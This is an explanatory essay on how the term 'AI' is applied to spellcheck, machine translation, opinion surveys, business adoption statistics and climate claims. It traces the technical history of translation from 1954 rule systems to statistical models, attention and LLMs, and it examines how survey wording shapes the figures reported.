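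Less controlled requests can change much more than grammar. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student had written that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the two now contradict each other. Across the essays, the models' revisions changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did. The test was a little unfair to the models, though, because all three were small and cheap, and they also received a teacher's comments, some of which concerned the argument.

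The effect on style is better established. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories under three different instructions, producing 2,700 rewrites. All three models used fewer contractions, fewer words like "I" and "my", and longer and more varied words. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made these changes about a third smaller but didn't reverse them. The instructions were to "improve" or "rewrite" the stories, so the finding applies more to rewriting tools than to punctuation correction.

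Everyday writing software now mixes these methods. Van Nuenen lists grammar checkers, predictive text and chat-based assistants among the tools that routinely intervene in what people write. A single document editor may use a word list to underline misspellings in red, a trained network to suggest grammar changes and an LLM to rewrite paragraphs, and the user has little way of knowing which one produced a given suggestion.

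### When did spellcheck become AI?

If AI means whatever AI laboratories produce, spellcheck was AI by 1971. But that definition also covers products of the Stanford laboratory that hardly anyone would call AI, such as a program showing who was logged on to the computer and, according to Earnest's website, a vending machine that offered customers a gamble and billed them by email.

Spellcheck became AI at a different date under each of Narayanan and Kapoor's three working tests. SPELL passes the first, since people need some training to spell. The 1990 program is the earliest one discussed here that clearly passes the second, because its behaviour came from examples. Only the LLM has the flexibility that the third requires.

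If spellcheck became AI at a single point, it was probably in 1990, when spelling correction became a case of machine learning. Kernighan and colleagues never mention artificial intelligence in their paper, and they credit the method to speech recognition. For users, little changed in 1990 except that the suggestions came in a better order. The change they notice came later, when the software started to write sentences.

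### "Spellcheck is AI too"

People who defend chatbots sometimes argue that their critics already use AI, since spellcheck is AI. That is a fair reply to someone who claims never to use AI, or who wants to ban everything called AI. It also answers the complaint that software which merely predicts words can't be useful to a writer, since *Correct* picked its words by probability and was useful.

Most objections to chatbots are more specific than that, and each one needs checking separately. One concerns authorship. The 1990 program could only return words from its list that were one typing error away from what the typist had typed, which for "acress" meant six words, so the sentence remained the writer's own. An LLM has no such limit, and in the self-driving essay it changed what the student was arguing. Someone can therefore consistently accept the first kind of help and object to the second.

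*Correct* resembles chatbots in its training data more closely than critics may expect, because it also learned from other people's writing, those 44 million words of news. But it kept only word counts and tables of letter errors, so nobody could get a news story out of it or use it in place of a reporter. A critic who objects to any learning from other people's text should therefore object to *correct* too, but one who objects only to software competing with the people it learned from need not.

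LLMs need far more computing than earlier spellcheckers. To rank the candidates for "acress", the 1990 method multiplies seven pairs of numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small LLM that Karpo and Chernodub also tested, has about eight billion weights and uses practically all of them for every piece of a word it produces. A chatbot's electricity use therefore can't be estimated from that of a word list.

Another weakness of the defence is that "spellcheck" has become an umbrella term as well. "You already use this" is true if the critic's grammar checker runs on an LLM, but an equivocation if it uses a word list. Even when the software is the same, some objections to chatbot writing apply to correction and others don't. A writer who asks an LLM to fix the commas, and gets back the text otherwise unchanged, has given up no authorship, which is a problem for any rule requiring writers to disclose the use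 of "AI". But the model still learned from the same books and articles, and used about as much electricity as it would have used to write a paragraph of its own.

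## Machine translation: from hand-written rules to large language models

Machine translation is older than the term "artificial intelligence". On 7 January 1954, nineteen months before the Dartmouth proposal, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Like spellcheck, translation software has since moved from hand-written rules to statistical methods, neural networks and LLMs. Spellcheck took its methods from other fields, but translation research produced the design that chatbots now use.

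### Six rules and 250 words

An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Roman letters, onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed the English translations. For example, it translated "Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechyi" as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The program had 250 stems and endings and six grammar rules. It handled just over sixty sentences, which the organisers had picked to suit it.

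The rules relied on code numbers in the dictionary. The Russian for "major general" is "gyeneral mayor", with the words in the opposite order, so the linguists gave "gyeneral" the code 21 and "mayor" the code 110. Whenever the computer reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

IBM's press release described the computer as an electronic "brain". Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. The researchers called their subject "mechanical translation", which was also the title of a journal that MIT scholars started that year. The demonstration raised enormous expectations despite this plain name, so a narrow label doesn't prevent hype if the public sees only the sentences that work.

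The US government spent about $20 million on the research over the following decade. The agencies funding it then asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. The committee's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, took "machine translation" to mean producing a useful translation of a source text with no human translating or editing. By that definition, nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. After eight years of work, the Georgetown group had needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human ones.

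The committee was right about the technology of the time, but its conclusion depended partly on how it defined machine translation. In one test it cited, people reading uncorrected machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people reading a human translation. That is a poor result for a published translation, but tolerable for a scientist who only wants to know whether a Russian paper is worth translating properly.

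Funding for machine translation collapsed, and the term fell out of favour too. The Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, founded in 1962, dropped "Machine Translation" from its name in 1968.

### SYSTRAN and the years of rules

Some people carried on, including Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project and founded SYSTRAN in 1968. The US Air Force began using its software in 1970 to read Soviet technical documents, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976.

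A rule-based translator of this type looks up each word, works out the sentence's grammar, applies rules that convert its structure into that of the other language, and puts the words into their correct forms. The French sentence "Tu me manques" shows why the conversion step matters. Word for word it is "You me miss", but it means "I miss you". The dictionary entry for "manquer" therefore needs a rule that swaps the subject and object, and a way to recognise other meanings, such as missing a train, where no swap applies.

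The software was predictable, and its engineers could trace a mistake to a rule and fix it. But languages have many verbs like "manquer", and a new rule could spoil sentences that the software had previously translated correctly. It was still good enough to stay in use for years. SYSTRAN's software powered Babel Fish, the free translation page that the search engine AltaVista launched in 1997, and Google used SYSTRAN for most languages until 2007.

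### Learning from the Canadian parliament

In the late 1980s a group at IBM proposed translating without hand-written grammar rules. An anonymous reviewer of their 1988 paper wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". Peter Brown, Stephen Della Pietra, Vincent Della Pietra and Robert Mercer set out the full method in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993). They used the noisy-channel formula, which their contemporaries applied to correcting typos, and about 1.8 million English-French sentence pairs from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

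The formula needs the probability that a given English word produces a given French one. Sentence pairs don't give this probability directly, because they don't mark which word goes with which. The IBM group's simplest model estimates it by the same kind of repeated guessing as the 1990 spelling corrector. Suppose the model is trained on only two pairs: "the house" with "la maison", and "the flower" with "la fleur".

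At the start, "maison" is equally likely to come from "the" or "house", so the program gives each of them half a point, and it does the same for the other French words. "The" gets half a point for "la" from each of the two pairs, one point in total, and half a point each for "maison" and "fleur". The program therefore estimates that "the" produces "la" 50% of the time and the other two words 25% each. "House" has half a point each for "la" and "maison", so the estimate for each is 50%.

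In round two, "house" produces "maison" 50% of the time and "the" only 25%, so "house" now gets two-thirds of the credit for "maison" instead of half. The program then recalculates the percentages and repeats the process.

| Round | "the" gives "la" | "the" gives "maison" | "house" gives "maison" | "house" gives "la" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 57% | 43% |
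| 3 | 69% | 15% | 64% | 36% |
| After many | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

The program has learned that "house" is "maison" in French partly by comparing two translated phrases, "the house" / "la maison" and "the flower" / "la fleur". "The" and "la" appear in both pairs, so it matches them with each other, which leaves "maison" for "house".

Real sentences need more than this, so the group's later models allowed for word order, and for one word producing several, as when "not" becomes "ne … pas". Other researchers later built systems that learned translations of whole phrases. The approach became known as "statistical machine translation", and in 2006 researchers held the first workshop under that name and Google launched its own statistical translator. By today's definitions this was machine learning, and therefore AI, but hardly anyone involved advertised it that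 way.

### Attention, and what came of it

A neural translator of the mid-2010s consisted of two connected networks. The encoder turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, and the decoder then wrote the translation one word at a time, the way an LLM writes its answers.

In 2014 *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, introduced a mechanism, soon known as "attention", that let the decoder weight the source words differently at every step. Attention is a looser form of IBM's earlier alignment, hence "Align" in the title, and is recalculated for every word of output.

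Google switched to neural translation in September 2016, starting with Chinese to English. Its engineers reported that the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than their statistical system when people judged isolated simple sentences. That December, the *New York Times Magazine* covered the switch in an article titled "The Great A.I. Awakening". If one moment has to mark when translation became "AI" in the news, this is a reasonable choice, although Google Translate had already been learning from data for ten years.

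In June 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Earlier networks had read a sentence word by word. The Transformer relates every word to all the others at once, so chips can do the calculations in parallel and training is much faster.

To translate "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" into French, a translator has to know whether "it" is the animal ("il") or the street ("elle"). For "it", the network calculates a score for each word from weights it learned in training. Suppose "animal" scores 3 and "street" scores 1, and ignore the other words. The network raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to each score, giving 20.1 and 2.7, then divides each result by their total, giving 88% and 12%. It replaces its numbers for "it" with a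 mixture, 88% from "animal" and 12% from "street". Later layers can use that mixture to choose "il".

A year later OpenAI built the first of its GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") models using only the transformer's decoder. Without a source sentence to translate, a decoder continues whatever text it is given, which makes it a language model. Chatbots are built on much larger models of this kind.

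Generative AI developed partly from translation research and partly from other fields, such as speech recognition. This shared history makes it hard to say what counts as generative AI. If the term means systems that produce text on request, it includes neural translators and, strictly speaking, the 1954 program. People who say they use translation software but avoid generative AI are usually objecting to software that composes its own text, as are some writers who use spellcheck, but the term doesn't distinguish that software from a translator.

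### How "AI" got into the product names

Researchers mostly kept to their own vocabulary. The 2006 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation became the Conference on Machine Translation in 2016, dropping "statistical" as neural networks were taking over but keeping the initials WMT. "AI" now appears in some workshop titles. The 2026 Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation included workshops on "AI-Based Translation" and "GenAI-Translated Content", though the association kept its name.

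Companies have used the label "AI" more freely. In *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate*, Google product manager Sheets (2025) told users in August 2025 that overcoming language barriers was now easier "thanks to AI". People were already translating about a trillion words a month with Google's tools. In December Google brought its Gemini LLMs into Translate, mainly to cope better with idioms and slang, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*. Translate had already run on neural networks for nine years, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2025) traces the company's investment in machine learning and AI back more than twenty. Yet heise online's headline, *Google integrates AI into Translate and expands learning tool*, suggested that Translate had contained no AI before. This is the AI effect again,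 except that the same product regained the label when it got a new model.

Microsoft offers both neural machine translation and LLM translation under one name, "Azure AI Translator". *Announcing a new Azure AI Translator API (Public Preview)* (Doss, September 2025) introduced an API that lets customers choose between the two for each request. Doss described LLM translations as more natural and fluent, but often slower to produce. Microsoft uses the dedicated neural system by default, and an LLM such as GPT-5.4 only if the customer selects it.

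### Dedicated translators against LLMs

Every year WMT's organisers collect new texts, have many systems translate them and, for some languages, pay people to mark the errors and score the results. In the subtitle of the 2024 report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) declared that the age of LLMs had begun but that machine translation was still an unsolved problem.

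By 2025, nearly every outside team in an annual machine translation competition had built its entry on an LLM, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). They included Systran, which used a nine-billion-weight European LLM. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model given no preparation beyond a prompt, finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs with human scoring. In 10 of those it equalled or beat the professional human translations. The organisers also included popular online translation services, with the names removed. Human scorers assessed one of these in six language pairs, and it scored below Gemini in all six, with 90.6 points to Gemini's 94.2 for Serbian and 51.8 to 77.6 for Icelandic.

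Human translators still did better in some languages. They scored 87.5 for Icelandic, ten points ahead of Gemini, and also came first for Japanese, Estonian and Egyptian Arabic. But *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that in the 2024 competition the human translation didn't come first in any of the three language pairs that experts had annotated in detail. WMT's human translations don't get the checking that a sworn translation or a published book would, so the competition doesn't compare machines with the best human work.

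The newest comparison is in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026). Two LLMs judged translations of the 2026 WMT texts, giving Microsoft Translator an average of 66.5 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 89.5, and Hy-MT3, Tencent's own LLM trained specially for translation, 85.6. The highest score, 92.6, went to a DeepSeek model that was also one of the two judges. A different LLM judge gave Microsoft 67.0, Hy-MT3 81.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol 81.7. The gap between Hy-MT3 and GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore uncertain, but their lead over Microsoft's conventional service looks real.

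LLM judges may also be biased toward certain kinds of translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* reports that FACET (2026), an LLM judge, ranked machine translations corrected by people highest and human translations done from scratch in the middle. The corrected translations may have been better, or FACET may favor translations that stay close to the wording of the original.

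The conventional service does much better on easier material. For simple sentences translated into and out of English, the Tencent team's judges gave Microsoft Translator 89.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol 95.2. Someone translating a hotel's opening hours may not notice the difference, and the dedicated system will probably answer faster.

### "AI-powered" translation on an emergency line

An Ohio city of 900,000 people bought a translator for text messages to its 911 emergency centre and announced it as "AI-powered". In *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) describe what happened when two of them visited the centre in September 2025. Downing is a social worker who helps immigrant victims of crime, and Court and Elsner are linguists at Ohio State University.

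The service supported 55 languages, but the press coverage didn't list them, and some of the languages most common in the county were missing. Two of Downing's colleagues tried it in their own languages. For Arabic, it supported only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which people rarely use in text messages. For Nepali, it could read only the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The colleague testing it wasn't sure how to type in Devanagari. The dispatcher saw the original message and the translation, but the person in trouble wasn't shown the translation or told that a machine was involved. The supplier had given the centre's staff no test results.

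Court and colleagues think the term "AI" contributed to this by giving the impression that a translator and a chatbot are the same technology, "with the same capabilities, costs, and problems". A buyer who believes that can make several kinds of mistakes.

Translation errors are the most obvious problem. A city official who has read that AI now translates as well as people has probably read about a system like Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 2025 WMT tests of translation into Egyptian Arabic, Gemini scored 60.6, human translators scored 78.5, and an anonymous online service scored 1.7. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, according to Kocmi and colleagues. The 911 service mostly has to translate in the other direction, but the buyer would still be wrong to treat one product's reputation in one set of languages as evidence about another product.

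Microsoft also prices neural translation and LLMs differently. It charges for neural translation by the character, so a customer can work out the bill from the length of the text. It charges for LLMs by the token, or piece of a word, and that can include a lot of text that nobody reads. At WMT25, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out intermediate working and produced 16.4 million tokens for the test, which cost $251. GPT-4.1 produced 3.5 million for $32, and the smallest models cost a dollar or two.

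A dedicated translation system can mistranslate a message or leave part of it out. An LLM can do that too, and because it can also follow instructions and hold a conversation, it may answer a caller's question instead of translating it. A safety check designed for a dedicated system wouldn't test for that. However, an LLM would be more likely to interpret Nepali written in Latin letters correctly.

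Court and colleagues ran into the same naming problem. They call the service "LLM-based" and put LLMs in their title, but they add in a footnote that, despite repeated attempts, they could not be certain how it worked. The supplier advertised its use of Microsoft's Azure, where dedicated neural translation is the default, and Microsoft had announced the LLM option only that month. The 911 translator may well not have been an LLM. Most of their advice would hold either way. They want suppliers to publish accuracy figures for each language, callers to know that a machine is translating, and a human interpreter to be available. They also want researchers to use more exact names, such as "LLM chatbot" or "machine-generated translation". The second name also covers SYSTRAN, but callers can learn the most important thing from it, that no person has translated the message.

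### Novels in translation

Literary translators objected when Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest publisher in the Netherlands, confirmed in November 2024 that it would try using AI to translate a few Dutch novels into English. The publisher said it would translate fewer than ten books, all commercial fiction whose English rights it did not expect to sell, with the authors' permission and one round of editing. Earlier that year, 36% of translators who answered a survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, said they had already lost work because of generative AI.

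"Machine translation with human editing" would have described the Dutch plan more exactly than "AI", which made it sound newer and more automatic. ALPAC examined the same arrangement in 1966. A better name would not have settled the dispute, because the translators' complaints about pay, and about how much of a book's style one round of editing can restore, apply equally to dedicated translation systems and LLMs. The name matters more for the survey, since a translator who had lost work to DeepL, a dedicated neural service launched in 2017, had to decide whether that counted as "generative AI".

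The publisher could cite WMT25, where literary texts scored higher than any other type. Kocmi and colleagues are cautious about that result, because annotators looking for errors may give high marks to a translation that has none but loses the author's voice. The English text was also an amateur story from a fan-fiction website, closer to commercial fiction than to the literary novels the publisher had ruled out.

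## Opinion surveys: what people have in mind when asked about "AI"

Many opinion polls ask about "AI" without saying what the word covers, so each respondent has to decide. In a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults for King's College London, 52% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. In the same survey, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, and 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to it. People can give up a chatbot fairly easily but not their bank's credit check, so the same person may have had different software in mind for different questions.

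### Asking about particular uses

Pollsters can avoid this problem by naming the use. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), researchers at that institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, worked with the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024 they asked 3,513 UK residents how beneficial they thought each of eight uses was and, separately, how much it concerned them. These are the results for six of the uses:

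| Use | Share who saw it as beneficial | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose LLMs such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

Software that assesses cancer risk from a scan ranked second for benefit, at 86%. The best-liked and worst-liked uses were 55 percentage points apart. Many people saw both benefits and concerns in the same use. Driverless cars worried the most people, yet 63% agreed that the cars would help people who have difficulty driving.

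Naming the technology instead of saying "AI" would solve only part of the problem. Mental health chatbots may run on the same LLMs as ChatGPT, but respondents' concerns about these chatbots outweighed the benefits they saw, while the reverse was true for general-purpose LLMs. The Ada Lovelace Institute is cautious about this comparison because respondents may not have known that the two could share a technology.

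The description of the use matters too. Fewer than half of the respondents saw a benefit in software that assesses eligibility for welfare. But in the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a separate survey in which people chose between pairs of AI applications, respondents were particularly positive about using AI to identify people in need of financial support. Both jobs could involve much the same calculation on much the same records, but the first description suggests that the state might refuse help, and the second that it might offer it. In the government survey, the application itself also generally influenced people's choices more than the risks or benefits attached to it.

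An average rating for "AI" can hide strong opinions about particular uses. Suppose everyone rates two uses from 0 to 10, giving cancer detection a 9 and mental health chatbots a 1. The average is 5, which wrongly suggests that people are indifferent.

Suppose people rate cancer detection 9 and chatbots 1, but a pollster asks only about "AI", so they rate whichever use comes to mind. If three-quarters of them think of cancer detection, the average is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7. A year later, after a lot of news about chatbots, only a quarter think of cancer detection, and the average is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. The average rating of "AI" has fallen by more than half, although people rate each use the same as before.

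The four-point rise in the King's College London poll could partly be a change of this kind. The broad question still has some use, because a person's general impression of AI may well affect whether they try a new product or support a party that promises to regulate the industry. Asking about eight uses one at a time wouldn't measure that impression.

### Opinion before and after ChatGPT

A Swiss study shows how hard it is to separate a change of opinion from a change in what the word "AI" brings to mind. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys, in November 2022. In the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of it and 45% had tried it.

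The researchers knew that people understand "AI" differently, so they gave everyone the same definition first. It described AI as "computer software that learns from data" and can then make decisions or predictions. The examples included Alexa, self-driving cars, shopping recommendations and facial recognition. They told respondents to ignore fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The definition excludes rule-based systems, and none of the examples was a system for writing text or making pictures.

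Respondents then rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share answering "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. The share who wanted humans to decide with no AI involved rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount in four or five of the seven cases (the paper's chart and text disagree).

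Baumann and colleagues think people may have become more sceptical because of news about biased systems and chatbots that make things up. But they warn that the change may also reflect shifting ideas of what counts as AI, and they can't be certain that everyone understood their definition the same way. Someone asked about a loan decision in 2022 might have imagined a program that scores credit histories, while in 2023 the same person might have imagined ChatGPT making the decision, which would be a much worse way to do it. The one-paragraph definition at the start of the questionnaire may not have been enough to counteract eight months of news about chatbots.

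British evidence suggests that at least some of the change was real. The first round of the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), covered over 4,000 adults in November 2022. The second round asked again about six of the same uses of AI, and concern had increased for all six. Concern about using AI to assess welfare eligibility rose from 44% to 59%. Perceived benefits hardly changed, except for a slight rise for police facial recognition.

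A program that reads cancer scans is hard to confuse with a chatbot, so a change in what people picture is a weaker explanation here than in Switzerland. It is still possible, because the researchers told respondents that every use on the list involved AI, and a worse reputation for "AI" could have affected answers about all of them. The two rounds also sampled people differently, and the Ada Lovelace Institute treats the comparison as only indicative.

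Baumann and colleagues suggest a better test, in which different groups get different definitions of AI in the same survey. If the answers varied a lot, researchers would know that the definition mattered and could estimate how much of the decline it might explain.

### The same system under different names

Experiments on names come close to that test. In the second experiment by Langer and colleagues, about the worker Chris, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm" and thought it less fair. But the name made no difference to their answers on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just, including whether it was free of bias.

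The experiment partly repeated an earlier one by Min Kyung Lee, who had used only the word "algorithm". Lee found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign maintenance work, but less than a manager to evaluate employees. In the repeat, people again trusted the manager more to evaluate employees, whatever the software was called. For assigning work, trust in a "computer program" or a "robot" did not differ significantly from trust in the manager, which matches Lee's result, but people trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less.

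Two groups of researchers could therefore describe the same system under different names and publish opposite conclusions about whether people trust machines to assign work. But the later study didn't reproduce Lee's result for assigning work even when it used her word, "algorithm", so the two studies must also have differed for some other reason, possibly chance.

In their first experiment, Langer and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the kind of system named would do 13 tasks worse or better than a human. The name hardly affected the ratings. Averaged over the tasks, the largest gap between any two names was under 0.2 points, and none of the names differed significantly from "artificial intelligence". The task made a much larger difference, with predicting the weather rated about 1.8 points higher on average than diagnosing mental illness.

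The task therefore made roughly ten times as much difference as the name. Langer and colleagues note that asking people to compare a system with a human may lead them to treat every name as "not a human", which would hide some of the name's effect. Even so, the pattern fits the British surveys. The word "AI" adds less to people's judgement once they know what the software is for, which a poll that asks only about "AI" doesn't tell them.

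### Using AI without knowing it

Another problem with surveys that ask people whether they use AI is that the pollster may disagree with their answers. Between 26 November and 4 December 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 US adults whether they had used a product with AI in it during the past week. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (Maese) reports that 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure.

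Gallup also asked about six kinds of product that it classed as using AI: virtual assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. In the same week 99% of people had used at least one of them, and 83% had used at least four. Gallup concluded that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it.

The 64% includes everyone who answered "no" or "not sure", so it depends on accepting Gallup's list. Gallup defined AI as computer systems that can do things that normally require human intelligence. Someone who watched a film on a streaming service could reasonably answer "no", because playing a film doesn't take human intelligence, even if the service used machine learning to recommend it. Navigation apps are debatable too, as the different labels for A* and Dijkstra's method show.

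Virtual assistants such as Alexa and Siri are the strongest case, because they talk. Among people who said they had used no AI, 35% had used an assistant that week, as had 47% of those who weren't sure. On this stricter count, about 24% of American adults had used AI without recognising it, which is still a lot of people but much less than two-thirds.

The Pew Research Center ran a similar test with six common uses of AI. Its *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports that many Americans know of common ways they might encounter AI, but fewer could identify all six.

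Another Pew survey shows that many people use "AI" broadly when a pollster asks about it, even if Steinbrueck is right that in conversation the word usually means chatbots and image generators. The survey, cited by Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, found that 57% of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, but only 33% had ever used a chatbot. So at least 24% of adults thought they were regularly interacting with AI without ever having used a chatbot. They must have had something else in mind, such as recommendations, voice assistants or the AI summaries in search results.

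The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asks about AI by type. In its 2025/26 survey, 97% of adults had at least heard of AI, and 56% had used AI that creates human-like text or speech in response to queries. The second figure is more informative because respondents knew roughly what they were being asked about, though the description also fits Siri and even ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

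### How many businesses use AI?

The US Census Bureau has had the same difficulty with businesses. From September 2023 it regularly asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and its examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition. The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to ask about AI in "any of its business functions", and 17.3% answered yes.

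The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old wording of its survey question was not about simple tasks such as drafting emails. Under the new wording, the share of firms reporting AI use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

The results by sector show which uses the old question missed. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, calculates that the new wording raised the figure for manufacturers by 159%, from about 5% to 12%. For professional services, such as law and accounting, it rose by 47%, from about 23% to 33%. A factory that used AI only to write adverts would have had to answer no to the old question, while a law firm that used it to draft contracts could answer yes, because it produces documents.

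The bureau changed the part of the question about what firms use AI for, but kept the term "AI". European data gives a better idea of the effect of the term itself. The European Union's business survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) found that about five times as many European firms used AI for any purpose as used it for production. About 7% of US firms used AI in production in early 2025, and the paper estimates that 34% used it for some purpose, assuming that American firms follow the European pattern.

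The new Census question found half as many. One explanation from the St. Louis Fed is that the American question uses a single general term with a few examples, so some firms may not think of their software as AI until they see it on a list. The Census Bureau did get higher figures in special supplements that used longer lists of technologies or business functions. But the 34% is an estimate, and American firms may use AI for fewer purposes outside production than European firms do.

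The narrow wording led several early papers to treat the low American figures as evidence that businesses were adopting AI slowly, and it left economists wondering why workers were so far ahead of their employers. The St. Louis Fed considers this gap mostly illusory.

Even after the rewording, American surveys from about the same time give very different results:

| Who answered | What the survey measured | Result |
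|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Individuals (Real-Time Population Survey) | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | Workers whose firm uses an LLM | 54% |
| Executives (Atlanta Fed) | Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the main reason is that the surveys count different things. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only about 27% of workers, and large firms use AI more. The Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with thousands of staff, while the executives' figures give the bank far more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees instead, which raises the 18% to 32%.

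Part of the large remaining gap between 32% and 78% probably comes from what counts as AI. The Atlanta Fed's list included robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a company could count as using AI if it had a robot arm that repeats fixed movements and has learned nothing from data. Allen also suggests that executives may feel pressure to say their companies use AI, because it makes them look efficient.

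The Census working paper found that the question of whether a business "uses" AI is ambiguous. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. If an employee drafts emails with ChatGPT on her own initiative, her boss can honestly answer that the business doesn't use AI.

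## Climate claims: the benefits of one technology, the energy use of another

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are "environmentally friendly". Nobody notices that both sides can be right, because one is talking about bicycles and the other about trucks.

The real argument about AI and the climate is similar. Companies cite the benefits of software that forecasts wind power or finds good roofs for solar panels, and critics cite the energy use of the data centres behind chatbots. Both sides have a point, but both sometimes apply it to the other kind of technology.

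### Sorting 154 claims

In February 2026, *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) sorted 154 claims that AI reduces greenhouse gas emissions. Campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Climate Action Against Disinformation, commissioned the work from Joshi, an energy analyst. The claims came from eight sources: four Microsoft publications, Google's 2025 environmental report, an academic article and two chapters of *Energy and AI*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

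Joshi classed 150 of the claims as "traditional" AI, meaning mostly specialised models that make predictions, interpret images or control machines. Only four concerned general-purpose generative AI such as ChatGPT, and all four came from a single Microsoft document from 2023. One was that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, helps developers write code up to 55% faster, which would cut emissions only indirectly. He found no case in which a tool like ChatGPT or Gemini had led to a substantial, verifiable reduction in emissions.

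Joshi counted narrow generative tools as "traditional" AI in his 97% figure. His example is a chatbot trained only on reports by the UN's climate panel, which most people would call generative AI. He grouped such tools with traditional AI because they differ greatly in scale from mass-market chatbots, which makes sense if the subject is energy. The figure therefore means that 97% of the claims were about something other than mass-market generative AI, and an unknown number of those still involved generated text or designs. The documents date from 2023 and 2025, so they aren't evidence of what the general-purpose models of late 2026 contribute to energy research.

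Joshi then checked the evidence for each claim. Only 26% cited published academic work, 29% cited corporate publications and 8% cited other sources, such as news reports or unpublished papers. The remaining 36% cited nothing. Some citations were poor. The IEA's source for a 5% fuel saving at the cruise company Carnival was a website called Sailor Speaks, which names no authors. Google claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced this figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which based it on its "experience with clients". Google was still using the figure in April 2025.

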